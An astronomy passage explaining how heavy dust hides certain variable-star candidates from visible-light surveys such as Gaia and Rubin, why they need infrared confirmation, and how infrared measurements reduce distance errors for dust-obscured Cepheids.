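Visible-light surveys cannot test the dustiest candidates. The SPHEREx team estimates that dust dims WTP16aakapb by about 29 magnitudes in visible light and WTP15aaavof by about 40, which leaves one part in 10¹⁶ of the latter's light. Even at 1 micrometre, near the long-wavelength end of Rubin's range, the same dust would dim WTP15aaavof by about 16 magnitudes, a factor of 2.5 million. At 3.4 micrometres it would dim it by only about two magnitudes, a factor of six.

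If Gaia or Rubin detects nothing at the position of such a candidate, that is not evidence against it. Astronomers have to confirm it in the infrared, with SPHEREx or ground-based telescopes. The Near-Earth Object Surveyor, which will continue NEOWISE's search for asteroids, should also provide new infrared measurements.

These hidden objects could be among the catalogue's most useful. Cepheids behind thick dust, for instance, could help map distant parts of the Milky Way. Suppose dust dims a Cepheid by 10 magnitudes in visible light, and an astronomer underestimates the dimming by 10 per cent. The star's corrected brightness is then one magnitude too faint, and its calculated distance is 58 per cent too large. At 3.4 micrometres, the same mistake changes the brightness by only about 0.05 magnitudes and the distance by about 2 per cent. NEOWISE also measured W1 and W2 at the same moment,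 so astronomers can follow how a Cepheid's infrared colour changes as it pulsates.
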